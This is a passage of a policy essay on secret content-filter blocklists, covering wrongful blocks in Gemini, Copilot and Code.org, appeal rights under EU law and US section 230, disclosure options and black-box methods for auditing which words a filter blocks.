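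By that test, vendors of blocklists have a better case than most. A word is only a weak sign of abuse, and a writer can replace it in seconds, whereas a borrower may need months to build a better payment record. Whether the replacement leads to a wrong decision depends on what the filter is for. If a forum uses it only to keep swear words off the screen, someone who reads the list and avoids its words has done what the forum asked. If the forum uses it to stop harassment, the same person can keep harassing people without the listed words. A patient who rewords a question about her breast to get it past the filter is correcting the filter's mistake.

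Secrecy does not prevent evasion. Google's advertising list was secret when The Markup (2021) tried 86 hate terms on it. The list blocked only 28, and the reporters found the blocks easy to get around. Twitch also hides its filter, but most of the hateful messages that AutoMod missed contained no swear words, so their writers would have learned nothing useful from a list. Anyone who can send a message can also test a word by checking whether the message appears, so a vendor can keep the whole list secret for a long time but cannot hide the words that people try.

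Researchers have modelled the choice between secrecy and openness mathematically, and their answers depend on what they assume people do when they can't see the rule. Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016), in *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, defined

$$\text{price of transparency}=\frac{\text{designer's cost when users can see the rule}}{\text{designer's cost when they cannot}}$$

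A value above 1 means the designer does worse when the rule is public than when it is secret. But the model assumes people behave strategically only when they can see the rule, which biases the comparison toward secrecy.

In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), Ghalme, Nair and colleagues assumed instead that people try to work out a hidden rule and act on their best guess. They defined the "price of opacity" as the error rate under secrecy minus the error rate under openness, for classifiers designed to withstand gaming. They found a condition that guarantees a positive price, meaning that secrecy causes more errors. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) also identifies a broad set of conditions under which a firm gains from openness.

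Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, studied rules that change over time, as managed blocklists do. In their model, people can't see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of past ones, in which each version counts γ times as much as the version that replaced it. In the worst case, secrecy multiplies the decision-maker's mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9, or by the number of different profiles that people can disguise as the same one, depending on the setting. This is partly because people adapt to rules that are no longer in force. In the same way, a health charity might go on avoiding "breast" for years after a vendor had deleted it from a blocklist.

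These results mean a vendor can't simply assume that secrecy makes its filter more accurate, but they don't settle whether it does for blocklists. Shao and colleagues assume that some rule would make no mistakes once people had adapted to it. No word list could do that, because a list can't separate friendly from hostile uses of the same slur.

### Algospeak

Harmless users try to get past filters too. *Stronger Together* (2025), a paper on hate speech research, defines algospeak as vocabulary that people use to evade automated moderation, and notes that some use it to discuss sensitive topics. Someone writing about suicide or sex may therefore disguise words the same way someone sending abuse does.

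*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) describes a trade-off in which heavier disguise makes a message harder for a classifier to recognise but also harder for people to understand. Past a certain point, most readers can no longer follow most of the conversation. The paper is about malicious writers, but the trade-off applies to everyone else too, and it is worse for people writing for strangers. While criminals talking among themselves need only each other to understand, nurses giving advice on safer injecting may lose some of the people they are trying to reach with every word they disguise.

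Bans also lead users to coin code words, which lead to more bans. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes this cycle in content that promotes eating disorders, where some users also move on to images and sounds that a text filter can't read. Publishing a list might speed up the cycle, since users would learn of each ban immediately. But when the list is secret, people who have done nothing wrong have to guess which words are banned, and they will probably avoid some that aren't.

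The evasion argument is much stronger for some entries than for others. Criminals may drop a code as soon as they find it on a list, and detecting it is then no longer useful. But nobody learns much from finding a common swear word on a profanity list, and hardly any abuser would gain from knowing that "uterus", "gay" or "Muslim" was there. People whose speech is harmless most need to know about entries like these three.

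### A catalogue of slurs or criminal codes

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet, compiles a list of the codes offenders use to conceal this material. Only IWF members can see the list, which also includes words people use to look for the images. According to IWF's *Keywords list*, it grew from 453 terms in 2019 to 5,247 in December 2020, after a research project. Publishing the list would warn offenders to change their codes and tell anyone who wanted such images what to search for. The second harm would occur even if no offender changed a code, so this list has the strongest case for secrecy of any discussed here.

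A list of slurs could similarly give harassers new vocabulary, and it is unpleasant for the people the slurs target to read. But Shutterstock's list is freely available, and harassers rarely need help finding the best-known slurs. The Oversight Board had asked Meta to remove "transgenderism" from its published hate speech rules. Engadget's *Meta tells the Oversight Board it isn't removing the word 'transgenderism'* quotes Meta's reply that transparency "may sometimes require including language considered offensive to some". A vendor worried about upsetting readers could put a warning in front of the list.

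Neither concern applies to "liberal" or "lactation". If a vendor hides its whole list because part of it is offensive, it also hides the harmless words that it should probably never have listed.

### A commercial asset

Vendors may keep a list secret because a competitor could copy it in seconds, while they may have paid speakers of dozens of languages to find offensive words and keep up with changes in meaning. Courts and regulators sometimes have to weigh claims like this. Cofone and Strandburg describe how a group of American insurers, including State Farm and AIG, withheld their scoring models from a consumer organisation by arguing that the models were trade secrets.

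The argument that secrecy stops competitors from copying a list is weak for common English swear words, which anyone can download free. Customers of a cloud service mostly pay for software that checks every message quickly and for someone to keep the list current. A carefully researched list in a language that the free lists cover badly could be worth protecting. Even then, the vendor could license it to customers instead of hiding it. The vendor could also publish a false-positive rate for each dialect without giving competitors any words to copy.

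Publishing a list can also harm people the vendor may never deal with. Developers copy public lists for uses they don't suit, as Google's engineers did when they filtered C4 with Shutterstock's list. If AWS published its profanity list, developers would probably copy it, including any mistakes, into many other products within months. Outsiders could then find those mistakes, but AWS's corrections might not reach the copies.

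### Campaigns over single words

A vendor that published its list might have to defend thousands of separate decisions, and the people with the strongest feelings would choose which ones to argue about. Public anger can also be expensive. In 2017, companies boycotted YouTube because their advertisements had appeared beside extremist videos. PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2023) quotes David Holz, founder of the image generator Midjourney, explaining that ban: "We just want to minimize drama." Holz was defending the ban, not its secrecy, but a company that wants to avoid drama also has a reason to hide its list.

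Companies face campaigns over their blocklists even when the lists are secret. The Xi Jinping ban became public after the Washington Post reported Holz's comments. Google had never published its advertising blocklist, but in April 2021 the civil rights group Color of Change wrote to its executives to object to blocks on particular phrases, including "Black girls matter" and "civil rights" (quoted in The Markup, 2021). When a secret entry becomes public, the company has to defend both the entry and the decision to hide it.

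Some campaigns also correct mistakes, as one by breast cancer patients did at AOL. Nandini Jammi, a critic of the companies that make blocklists for advertisers, told The Markup, "There is no way for us to challenge a decision" when nobody can see what the company has blocked. But publicity doesn't reliably improve a list. Google responded to The Markup by blocking more racial-justice terms, and if lists were public, people would ask vendors to add words as well as delete them. Adding a word is usually safer for the vendor, so public pressure could make some lists longer and worse. A vendor that required evidence for every addition, as Meta does for slurs, would have a reason to refuse requests that lacked it.

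### A list that changes too fast to document

The online games platform Roblox (2026) describes a rules-based filter designed to block new violations within minutes of real-world events. Meta says its guidance for moderators, including its list of slurs, "is constantly being updated". Such a list would be out of date by the time a vendor had printed it in a manual.

A dated file would solve most of that problem. The filter has to load each new version of the list before applying it, so the vendor could save a copy automatically. The IWF sent its keywords to members every month in the year the list grew more than elevenfold. Staff choose emergency additions in a hurry and may forget to remove them, so those words need a record more than most.

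### What openness did for the "Dirty, Naughty" list

Shutterstock's list is the best example of what outsiders can learn when a blocklist is published. Dodge and colleagues could connect pages missing from C4 to words on the list, and Stranisci and Hardmeier could run the same list over web pages collected years later. Neither test would have been possible with a secret list, and the first also required the text that Google had removed.

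However, being public did not keep the list up to date. C4 is good evidence that openness makes errors measurable, but it is almost no evidence of how much evasion a chat platform would face if it published its list. Some pages that survived the C4 filter contained disguised swear words, but their writers were probably avoiding filters on the sites where they posted, since few of them would have known that Google was building C4. In a live chat, an abuser could read the list and use it to evade the filter the same day.

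### Between secrecy and publication

Vendors can disclose parts of a list, or show it only to certain people.

| Disclosure | What an abuser gains | What an affected speaker gains |
|---|---|---|
| The matched term | Confirmation of a word they have just typed | The chance to reword the message or dispute the entry |
| Categories and selection criteria | Almost nothing | Grounds for arguing that a word doesn't belong |
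| A lookup service for deployers | One answer per guess, if they can get an account | A deployer that can check important words before launch |
| The whole list, under contract | Everything, if a customer leaks it | A deployer that can find bad entries and explain blocks |
| The whole list, for vetted researchers | Almost nothing without a leak | Evidence of unfair treatment, but no help with a particular block |
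| A change log | News of which codes the vendor has noticed | A way to learn when an entry changed, and perhaps why |

For most lists, the best compromise is to tell users which word was blocked. In 2023 Midjourney banned words such as "placenta" and "cervix" to stop people from making shocking images. PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans Words About the Reproductive System to Fight AI Porn* (2023) reports that Midjourney flagged the banned word for the user, though in some cases it also locked people out for a while for trying one. If it hadn't identified the word, an illustrator of medical textbooks could have been locked out repeatedly while guessing which one was banned. For code words used by criminals, however, a vendor has good reason not to confirm a match.

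A writer who is given a general reason but isn't told which word broke the rule may wrongly conclude that the company objected to their political opinion. In a case about a post on Armenians in Azerbaijan, Facebook told the writer that the post was hate speech but not that it contained a slur. The Oversight Board asked Facebook to always tell users which specific rule it was enforcing.

A company can explain its list without printing the words on it. Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists* defines a slur and lists acceptable uses. Outsiders can then argue that an entry doesn't meet the definition, as the Oversight Board did with "tugeges". They can also check whether Meta does what it promises. Meta promises an annual audit on the page, but it told the Oversight Board in the Kenyan case that the frequency depends on its resources.

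Nobody can tell from the criteria alone whether a particular word is listed. SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights organisation, made a similar complaint about Meta's separate list of dangerous organisations and people. It found Meta's explanation of how it removes names from that list too vague, and called for the company to publish the full list.

A lookup service lets people check whether a word is on a blocklist, one word at a time. GitHub in effect provided an unlimited one when it shipped Copilot's list as hashes, because outsiders could test as many guesses as they liked. A vendor could limit the number of lookups. At 100 a day, a school could check 300 words from its biology syllabus in three days, while someone checking a 100,000-word dictionary would need 1,000 days. Ten accounts would cut that to 100 days, so a limit slows copying without preventing it. The school would also miss any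 listed word it hadn't thought to check.

Showing deployers the whole list avoids that problem. The IWF already does something similar with its list of web addresses, which it supplies over a secure connection under a licence that forbids disclosure. Terms that strict make sense for child abuse material but would suit a profanity list poorly, because a landlord could learn why its chatbot had blocked a tenant and be forbidden to tell them. A better contract would let deployers tell the person affected which word was responsible. A cloud vendor with thousands of customers should also expect someone to leak the list eventually, so sharing the whole list suits words whose exposure would do limited harm.

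Vetted researchers are a smaller group and could run the list over large collections of text to compare error rates. Their agreement would have to let them publish those rates and examples of bad entries, or the affected speakers would learn nothing new.

A change log with a date and reason for each entry would help answer questions that even the Oversight Board couldn't, such as why Meta reviewed "zamel" when it did. For code words used by criminals, the log could give only the number of terms added, or name the terms after offenders had stopped using them.

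A vendor could publish the ordinary swear words, anatomical terms and names of groups on its list, and show the code words used by criminals only to deployers under contract and to vetted researchers. The vendor would still decide which words were too dangerous to publish, and might be tempted to withhold "liberal" or "Palestine" to avoid embarrassment. Researchers who could read the unpublished part could catch that.

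## Can someone blocked by a hidden list find out why and appeal?

If a vendor showed its whole list to vetted researchers, a patient whose question it had blocked would still not know what had happened to her message. She needs contestability, the practical ability to learn why a filter blocked something, challenge the decision and get it corrected. That takes five steps:

1. She gets notice that a filter stopped the message.
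2. She gets a reason, ideally the word that matched.
3. She reaches a person with the power to overrule the filter.
4. That person corrects her case, and the message goes through.
5. The vendor corrects the list, so that the word doesn't block the next person.

A company can easily stop after the fourth step. Rockwood's schools unblocked the Trevor Project for their older students, but that didn't change the vendor's "human sexuality" category for other districts.

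### A Spanish lesson that stopped at purple

In November 2024 a developer was using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to translate a collection of texts into Filipino. *Wrongfully blocked and flagged text as PROHIBITED_CONTENT and BLOCKLIST* reproduces one of them, a plan for teaching Spanish to children aged five to seven. Gemini stopped partway through the colours, after "morado" (purple). The next colours were pink, white and black, and the Spanish for black is "negro".

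Google's testing page showed the notice "Content not permitted", with a link for editing the safety settings. The developer had already set all of them to block nothing, and they had no effect on this block. The response to the developer's own software contained the code BLOCKLIST but not the word that triggered the block.

Another forum member advised the developer to remove the colour after "blanco", which was "negro" and probably the cause. A GitHub thread supports this guess. In *HARM_CATEGORY_CIVIC_INTEGRITY* (TomToms55, 2024), which began as a question about a new Gemini filter for election topics, a developer called kripper said that Gemini was blocking every prompt containing "negro", even in the place name Río Negro. The lesson plan broke off a few words before "negro", presumably because the filter checks text in chunks before displaying it.

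If that is right, the entry affects speakers of some languages more than others. Spanish speakers need the word to describe coffee, hair and shoes, and a Portuguese astronomer needs it to write about black holes, whereas English speakers hardly use it. Nobody in these threads measured how often the entry caused a block, and the complaints concern models from 2024.

Mark Daoust, whom GitHub labels a collaborator on Google's project, replied that Gemini had two sets of safety checks: "One set you can control, the other you can't." BLOCKLIST belonged to the second. He didn't explain how to get an entry changed. kripper moved the complaint to a separate thread. On Google's forum, the member who had identified the word said that people had reported the problem before and that Google had not corrected it.

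The developer who was transcribing legal documents got even less. In *finishReason `BLOCKLIST`*, that developer asked for the list, and also asked how to turn the block off and whether Gemini could mask the forbidden term instead. The only reply, from someone not identified as Google staff, suggested telling the model to censor offensive language. That might have worked for this developer, who was willing to accept asterisks, but a lawyer who needed the exact wording of an insult for a discrimination claim couldn't use a censored transcript.

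People who ask for help may also have to reveal the blocked text. When bkz complained about blocks in *Why the API is so censored?*, one person replied that internal filters ran separately from the user's settings, and another asked to see the prompt. A developer working on confidential legal documents can't post them on a public forum.

Google's guide now lists two things that Gemini's fixed filters block in answers: child sexual abuse material and personally identifiable information. A developer who read it would have no reason to suspect that the name of a colour could trigger a block.

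### Copilot, Code.org and Glint

Copilot's suggestions stopped at "gender" without any notice to programmers, as they might if Copilot had nothing to suggest. One commenter in *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects* called on the developers to fix it, and another reported that the behaviour was "still on today". None of the replies in the saved thread comes from anyone identified as GitHub staff.

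The closest thing to an official reason is a January 2024 answer in GitHub's FAQ, which mentions filters that block offensive language in prompts and avoid making suggestions in "sensitive contexts". "Gender" might count as a sensitive context, but a programmer can't tell from this answer which words do. GitHub also advises customers who use Copilot for decisions about matters like housing or healthcare to make sure that the people affected can appeal. A missing code suggestion is much less serious, but Copilot's own users would also benefit from a way to appeal.

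Code.org, which teaches programming in schools, gave a much better answer. In *AI and Machine Learning Lesson 15*, leachlisa reported that students couldn't save their work because the site accused them of using profanity or asking for personal information. They were using data that Code.org had supplied. Another forum member suspected the school's own filter. Then Dan, a Code.org curriculum writer, explained that "sex" had been on Code.org's profanity list for several years and that some of its datasets had a column with that name. Code.org already knew about the bug but hadn't fixed it. Dan advised students to avoid the column in the meantime and gave an address for reporting the problem.

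The teacher got a reason and someone to contact, but her students still couldn't use the data. Code.org controls both the filter and the lesson, so it could easily give her an honest answer, but its engineers still had to weigh the fix against their other work.

Microsoft has refused to disclose the list of words that Glint, its employee survey product, flags as sensitive. In *Confirm list of sensitive words*, Mark_Stanton (2024) asked for the words because a client wanted to compare them with its own list. Five weeks later, a Microsoft employee replied that Microsoft considered the list its intellectual property. Glint flags comments rather than blocking them, so nobody lost a message, but the client couldn't check the words.

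| Complaint | Notice | Reason | Person with power to decide | Case corrected | List corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, lesson plan | Yes | A code; another user guessed the word | None offered | Only by removing the word | Not at the time of the thread |
| Gemini, legal documents | Yes | A code | None replied | A suggested workaround | No sign of it |
| Copilot, "gender" | No | Users inferred it | None replied | Users disguised the word | Not when the last user commented |
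| Code.org, "sex" | Yes | Staff named the word | A support address | Not yet | Not yet |

These forum complaints show how much users have to work out for themselves, but they can't be used to estimate how often appeals fail, because people who got a quick fix from customer support had no reason to post.

### What platforms in Europe have to explain

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) is Europe's main law on content moderation. It covers hosting services, which store what users provide, and puts extra duties on online platforms, which also share it with the public. Five articles matter most to someone whose post disappears.

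| Article | What the company must do | Small forum | Larger platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Describe its moderation rules and tools in its terms, and enforce them with due regard for freedom of expression | Yes | Yes |
| 15 | Report yearly on moderation, including the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools | No | Yes |
| 17 | Give the writer a statement of reasons | Yes | Yes |
| 20 | Accept complaints free of charge for at least six months, with qualified staff supervising the decisions | No | Yes |
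| 21 | Engage with an independent dispute body if the user takes the case there | No | Yes |

Here, a small company is one with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million. The Act covers services normally provided for payment, including payment from advertisers, so a hobby forum with no income may fall outside it altogether.

*Article 17* of the European Union's Digital Services Act is the most useful provision for someone blocked by a word. It requires a statement of reasons that gives the facts behind the decision, discloses any use of automated tools, identifies the rule the post broke, explains why the post broke it, and describes how to seek redress. The explanation must be as specific as reasonably possible, so a forum whose filter returns the matched word could hardly leave that word out. If the filter returns only "true", the forum can honestly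 reply that software found profanity, and the Act doesn't require it to choose a vendor whose filter reports more.

It is also unclear whether Article 17 covers a post that the software refuses before publication. The duty applies when a host restricts the visibility of information a user has provided. A forum might argue that it never accepted the post, while the writer could answer that submitting it counts as providing it.

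The right to complain under Article 20 depends on whether the space is public. According to the Act's introductory notes, a group isn't public if a person decides whom to admit, so a support group that vets its members would not count as an online platform. A newspaper's comments section may not count either, if it is only a minor addition to the news. In both cases the host would still have to give a statement of reasons, but would not have to offer a complaints procedure.

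A tenant using a landlord's chatbot has an even weaker claim. The chatbot isn't publishing anything, because its answers go only to the tenant, and it is unclear whether it counts as a hosting service.

On larger platforms, a person must supervise the handling of complaints, and users can then take the dispute to an independent body. Neither step guarantees that the list will be corrected. The independent body's decisions aren't binding, and the dispute is about one post. The platforms' yearly reports might show more about the list, but a platform can report a single error rate that hides a much higher one for some speakers. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must break down their accuracy figures by official EU language, but this would not reveal a problem with Arabic, which isn't an official EU language, or with a dialect of English.

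These articles put no duty on a vendor that only checks text and returns a verdict. The forum stores and publishes the posts. Even a cloud company that runs the forum's servers doesn't normally count as publishing them, according to the Act's introductory notes. So the small forum has to explain a decision even though the vendor may be the only one who knows the reason.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

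A case about credit scores applied European privacy law to a company in the vendor's position. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused to give a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract costing €10 a month. It had relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which rates people's creditworthiness. CK asked how the assessment worked, and Dun & Bradstreet argued that it didn't have to tell her more because the information was a trade secret.

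CK relied on two parts of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. When a company makes such a decision on the basis of a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the result. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

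The explanation she received was little help. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it supplied showed that she had very good credit, even though the actual assessment had led to the refusal.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied. The Court's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. It may be more useful to tell the person how different data would have changed the result.

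For a blocklist, that explanation takes only one sentence, which says that the filter would have let the text through without the word "negro". The vendor would have to disclose the matched word but could keep the rest of the list private.

The Court also limited companies' use of trade secrets to refuse access. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. National law can't rule out access every time a trade secret is involved. Microsoft's answer about Glint wouldn't be enough in such a case, though the client there was a business asking for a whole list, not a person asking about a decision.

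The Austrian authorities had ordered Dun & Bradstreet, not the phone operator, to explain. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court had held in 2023 that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it. Someone could make the same argument about a filter vendor whose verdict a forum always follows.

I expect that argument to fail for most blocked posts. Losing a forum post rarely affects anyone as significantly as being refused a loan, though losing a job application or a tenant's report of a gas leak might. Unlike Dun & Bradstreet, which produced its own assessment of CK, a filter vendor normally processes messages on the deployer's behalf, so the deployer is responsible for answering requests under Article 15. The GDPR does require the vendor's contract to commit it to helping with those requests as far as possible.

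Even a strong claim can take years. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law, and more than five years later the Court of Justice ruled on questions about how to enforce that finding.

European law offers less help to people whose pages a blocklist removes from training data. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. Developers must describe in general terms how they avoided or removed illegal content, and the template lists keywords and classifiers as example methods. They don't have to give details that would reveal trade secrets. Most of the pages that Google removed from C4 were presumably legal, so a developer could complete this section without mentioning a list like Shutterstock's, and authors wouldn't learn that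 their pages had been removed.

### American law protects the vendor

The United States has no general federal law that makes a forum explain why it removed a post. Texas passed a law in 2021 that requires notice and an appeal, but only on social media platforms with more than 50 million monthly U.S. users. In 2024 the Supreme Court sent a challenge to that law back to the lower courts.

Section 230(c)(2) of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law, protects companies that filter in two ways. The first part protects a service that acts in good faith to restrict material it considers obscene, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects the material. The second part, which doesn't mention good faith, protects anyone who gives others the technical means to restrict such material, as filter vendors do.

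Zango gave people access to videos and games in return for showing them advertisements, and it sued Kaspersky, whose security software blocked its programs. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that Kaspersky was immune because it gave its customers the means to block material that Kaspersky considered objectionable. Judge Raymond Fisher agreed with the result but warned that a vendor could abuse such broad immunity by blocking a competitor or acting on a whim.

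Ten years later the same court limited the immunity in *Enigma v. Malwarebytes* (2019). Both companies sold security software, and Malwarebytes had begun flagging Enigma's products as potentially unwanted. The judges held, by two votes to one, that the immunity doesn't cover blocking a competitor to harm its business. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2020.

That exception would do little for a patient or a drag performer, because neither competes with the vendor and a careless list entry isn't an attack on a rival. A blocked speaker would also need a legal claim, and it is unclear what law, if any, a vendor breaks by putting "uterus" on a profanity list. Immunity removes one reason for vendors to explain their decisions, though they remain free to do so.

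### A recipe for black rice

Suppose two people in Valencia run a cookery forum funded by advertising. They rent it from a platform whose built-in filter comes from an American vendor. Ana posts a recipe for *arroz negro*, rice coloured black with squid ink. The filter hides her post because "negro" is on the vendor's list, where it was included as an outdated and often offensive English word for a Black person.

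Ana gets a notice that her post broke the rules, as Article 17 requires. An American forum could hide it without telling her.

The vendor gives only the label "profanity" as its reason, and the forum passes that on to Ana. She looks for a rude word and suspects *almeja*, which means clam but is also sexual slang in Spain. She replaces the clams with mussels, but the filter hides the recipe again.

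She writes to the owners, who can see at once that the recipe is harmless. If she named the dish in a public complaint, the filter would hide the complaint too. Something similar happened on a forum run by the chip maker STMicroelectronics. In *Can we drop this kindergarten **bleep** ?*, Pavel A. (2023) objected to its word filter. A community manager asked for specific examples, which are awkward to give on a forum that masks them.

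The owners want to help, but they can't exempt one word without switching off the whole filter, like the landlord whose chatbot blocked a tenant. If the filter skips administrators' posts, as Discord's does, they could post the recipe themselves. They could also ask Ana to call the dish something else. A larger platform would have to give her a formal complaints procedure, but its staff might also have no way to exempt a single word.

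Only the vendor can correct the list, and it has no contract with the forum or Ana. The owners can ask the platform to pass on their complaint, but the Digital Services Act doesn't require the vendor to answer it, and section 230 protects the vendor in its home country, the United States. The following week another member posts a recipe with *ajo negro* (black garlic), which the same list could block.

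The vendor may never find out how many harmless posts the entry blocks. Suppose it blocks 1,000 a month, spread evenly over 500 forums, so that each forum sees two. If one writer in ten complains, and one complaint in ten reaches the vendor, the vendor hears of only ten cases. It could count all 1,000 matches, but it couldn't tell from the count alone that they were recipes. The forums can recognise a recipe, but each has too few cases to see a pattern. Nothing in this arrangement makes the vendor share its data or the forums share their judgement.

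### Messages that disappear without notice

Ana at least knew that something had happened. If the filter had dropped her post silently, as Twitch apparently does with some slurs, she wouldn't have known there was anything to appeal. She might have thought that the site was slow or that nobody was interested in her post. In a private chat, the sender may conclude that a friend is ignoring her.

Article 17 still requires the host to send a notice in such a case if it has the writer's contact details, but a writer who doesn't know about the removal can't report that the notice is missing. The six-month period for complaining under Article 20 begins when the platform informs the user, so in theory someone who is never informed never loses the right to complain.

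Deployers can miss silent blocks too. A web service sends a status code with every reply, and 200 normally means success. A forum member explains in *FinishReason* that Gemini sends 200 even when it blocks a request, and puts the reason inside the reply. When one of its filters blocks an answer, Gemini also empties the field for the answer's text. If a hospital's developers counted only failed requests, they would record the blocked answer as a success, even though the patient saw a blank space.

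### What a contract could require

A deployer can't create a legal duty for the vendor to explain blocks to users, but it can negotiate for explanations in its contract. The most useful clause would require the vendor to return the matched word with every block and allow the deployer to tell the writer what it was. Bedrock can already return the matched word. The contract could make an exception for coded terms that criminals use.

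The next clause should let the deployer exempt a word. This matters more than a fast complaints service, because the forum's owners could publish Ana's recipe the same day without waiting for the vendor to agree. The vendor could also count the exemptions, so if 60 forums exempted "negro", it would have evidence that the entry was bad without anyone writing a complaint.

Correcting the list for everyone requires a commitment from the vendor. The vendor could agree to review a disputed entry within, say, ten working days, give a written reason if it keeps the entry, and tell its customers when an entry changes. It could also keep a record of each block for at least six months, to match the period for complaints under Article 20. A platform that resells the filter would need the same promises in its contract with the vendor to pass them on to the forum.

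A forum that wrote its own blocklist can more easily explain an entry, because it knows why the word is there. Staff on Discourse's support forum had blocked the word "thread", and members in *Why is the word "thread" not allowed on Meta?* asked for an error message that would tell people to write "topic" instead. Someone replied that the idea was under discussion.

A broken contract is also easier to sue over than a moderation decision. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a woman claimed that Yahoo broke an employee's promise to take down fake profiles of her. The same western appeals court held that section 230 barred her negligence claim but let her pursue a claim based on the promise. The case concerned a different part of section 230 from the one that protects filter vendors, but a deployer could make a similar argument if a vendor broke a promise to return the matched word.

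Two people running a cookery forum in Valencia will have to accept the platform's standard terms. A national health service, a large school district or a city government could refuse to buy a filter without these clauses. Once a vendor had built the exemption setting for a buyer that large, switching it on for the forum would cost little.

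## How can outsiders test a list they cannot read?

A national health service can use its contract with a filter vendor to require that the vendor disclose which word triggered a block. A patients' group, a journalist or a university usually has no such contract, so they can only run black-box tests and infer the list from what the filter blocks. Some of these tests take five messages, while others take hundreds of texts that somebody has to read first.

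### Narrowing a message down to one word

Suppose Ana, whose black rice recipe disappeared from the cookery forum, can send test messages to the filter. One sentence of the recipe has 16 words: "Cook the squid, stir in the ink and serve the arroz negro with plenty of aioli."

She sends the first eight words, and they pass, so the trigger should be in the last eight. She sends "serve the arroz negro", which the filter blocks, and then "serve the", which passes. That leaves "arroz" and "negro". "Arroz" passes, so the trigger is "negro". Each test halves the number of possible triggers, so four tests are enough for a 16-word text and 13 for a 5,000-word text.

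This works only if a single word is responsible. Suppose the list contained the phrase "and serve". Ana's first cut would split the phrase, every later piece would pass, and after four tests she would blame "aioli". She can catch this mistake by sending "aioli" alone as a fifth test.

If a message contains several listed words, a tester who searches by repeatedly halving it has to find one, delete it, resend the message and start again. Finding three listed words among 16 could take 15 tests, only one fewer than sending every word separately. The method can fail altogether against a classifier, which may block a sentence for the combined effect of many words but allow each half.

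Some systems identify the text they matched, so testers don't have to search for it. Bedrock can return the matched word, and Twitch shows moderators the fragment that AutoMod flagged, along with a label such as "Misogyny". Shukla and colleagues collected these fragments automatically, but got none for messages that disappeared before reaching AutoMod, where a blocklist seemed most likely.

### Changing one word

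An auditor can also test a suspected word with pairs of sentences that differ only in that word, such as "I found a lump in my breast" and "I found a lump in my neck". If the filter blocks only the first, the word "breast" triggered the block.

A pair shows that a word matters, but not how often it affects anyone. Listing a word that people use once a year does them little harm. To estimate the total harm, the auditor needs real text from the people affected.

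Pairs also help distinguish a list from a classifier. The auditor puts the same word into many sentences, including jokes, quotations and versions with the words in scrambled order. A plain list will block all of them. If even one gets through while the filter is running, the filter is using something other than a plain list.

If a filter blocks a word in 59 out of 59 randomly chosen sentences, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that it would block the word in at least 95 percent of similar sentences. This doesn't prove that the filter uses a word list, because a classifier could easily behave the same way, as Google's did with statements about Jewish people in Hartmann's tests.

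Misspellings can also help outsiders tell whether a filter uses a list. When Shukla's team disguised 50 sensitive words and phrases in six ways, the share that AutoMod caught fell from 100 percent to as little as 4 percent, depending on the disguise. This suggests a list, but classifiers can also miss odd spellings, and a filter that normalises text before checking its list will catch many of them. Vendors can also combine the two, using a list to select messages and a model to review them. Outsiders can usually conclude only that a filter behaves like a list for the words tested.

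Audits aimed at blocklists are rare, partly because researchers have found blocklists less interesting. Shukla and colleagues surveyed the 43 largest platforms for user content and looked for trained moderation tools that they could test in private. They reasoned that testing a platform that used only a blocklist would measure only how comprehensive the list was. This reasoning leaves out the question of what the list wrongly includes.

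### Comparing acceptable speech from two groups

To measure a disparate effect, an auditor collects acceptable texts from two groups, sends them all to the filter and compares the false-positive rates. The number of texts needed depends mostly on the size of the gap. For two true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each group needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a gap where none exists to 5 percent, the usual significance level. The 0.84 sets the audit's power, its chance of detecting a real gap, at 80 percent. If the filter wrongly blocks 10 percent of one group's texts and 5 percent of the other's, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 texts per group.

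| True false-positive rates | Texts needed per group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 1% | about 100 |
| 10% and 5% | about 430 |
| 2% and 1% | about 2,300 |
| 10% and 9% | about 13,500 |

An audit may find no significant gap between groups because it tested too few texts. With 100 texts per group, it would detect a difference between removal rates of 10 and 5 percent only about a quarter of the time. A vendor could truthfully report that such an audit found no significant bias.

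Judging the test texts takes people much longer than sending them to a moderation service. The five services that Hartmann and colleagues tested accepted between one and 25 queries a second, so even the slowest could check 860 texts in about 15 minutes. If three people each spent a minute deciding whether each text was acceptable, they would need 43 hours in total. The reviewers would also need to know the dialect, or they might throw out the harmless sentences that the audit is meant to test.

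The formula is for independent texts, but messages by the same person are not independent. If each person contributes ten messages and the correlation between one person's results is 0.1, the auditor needs about 820 messages per group instead of 430. It is usually better to collect fewer messages from each person and include more people.

The texts in the two collections should also match in length and subject. A word list blocks long texts more often than short ones, so comparing one group's tweets with another's blog posts could create or hide a gap in block rates.

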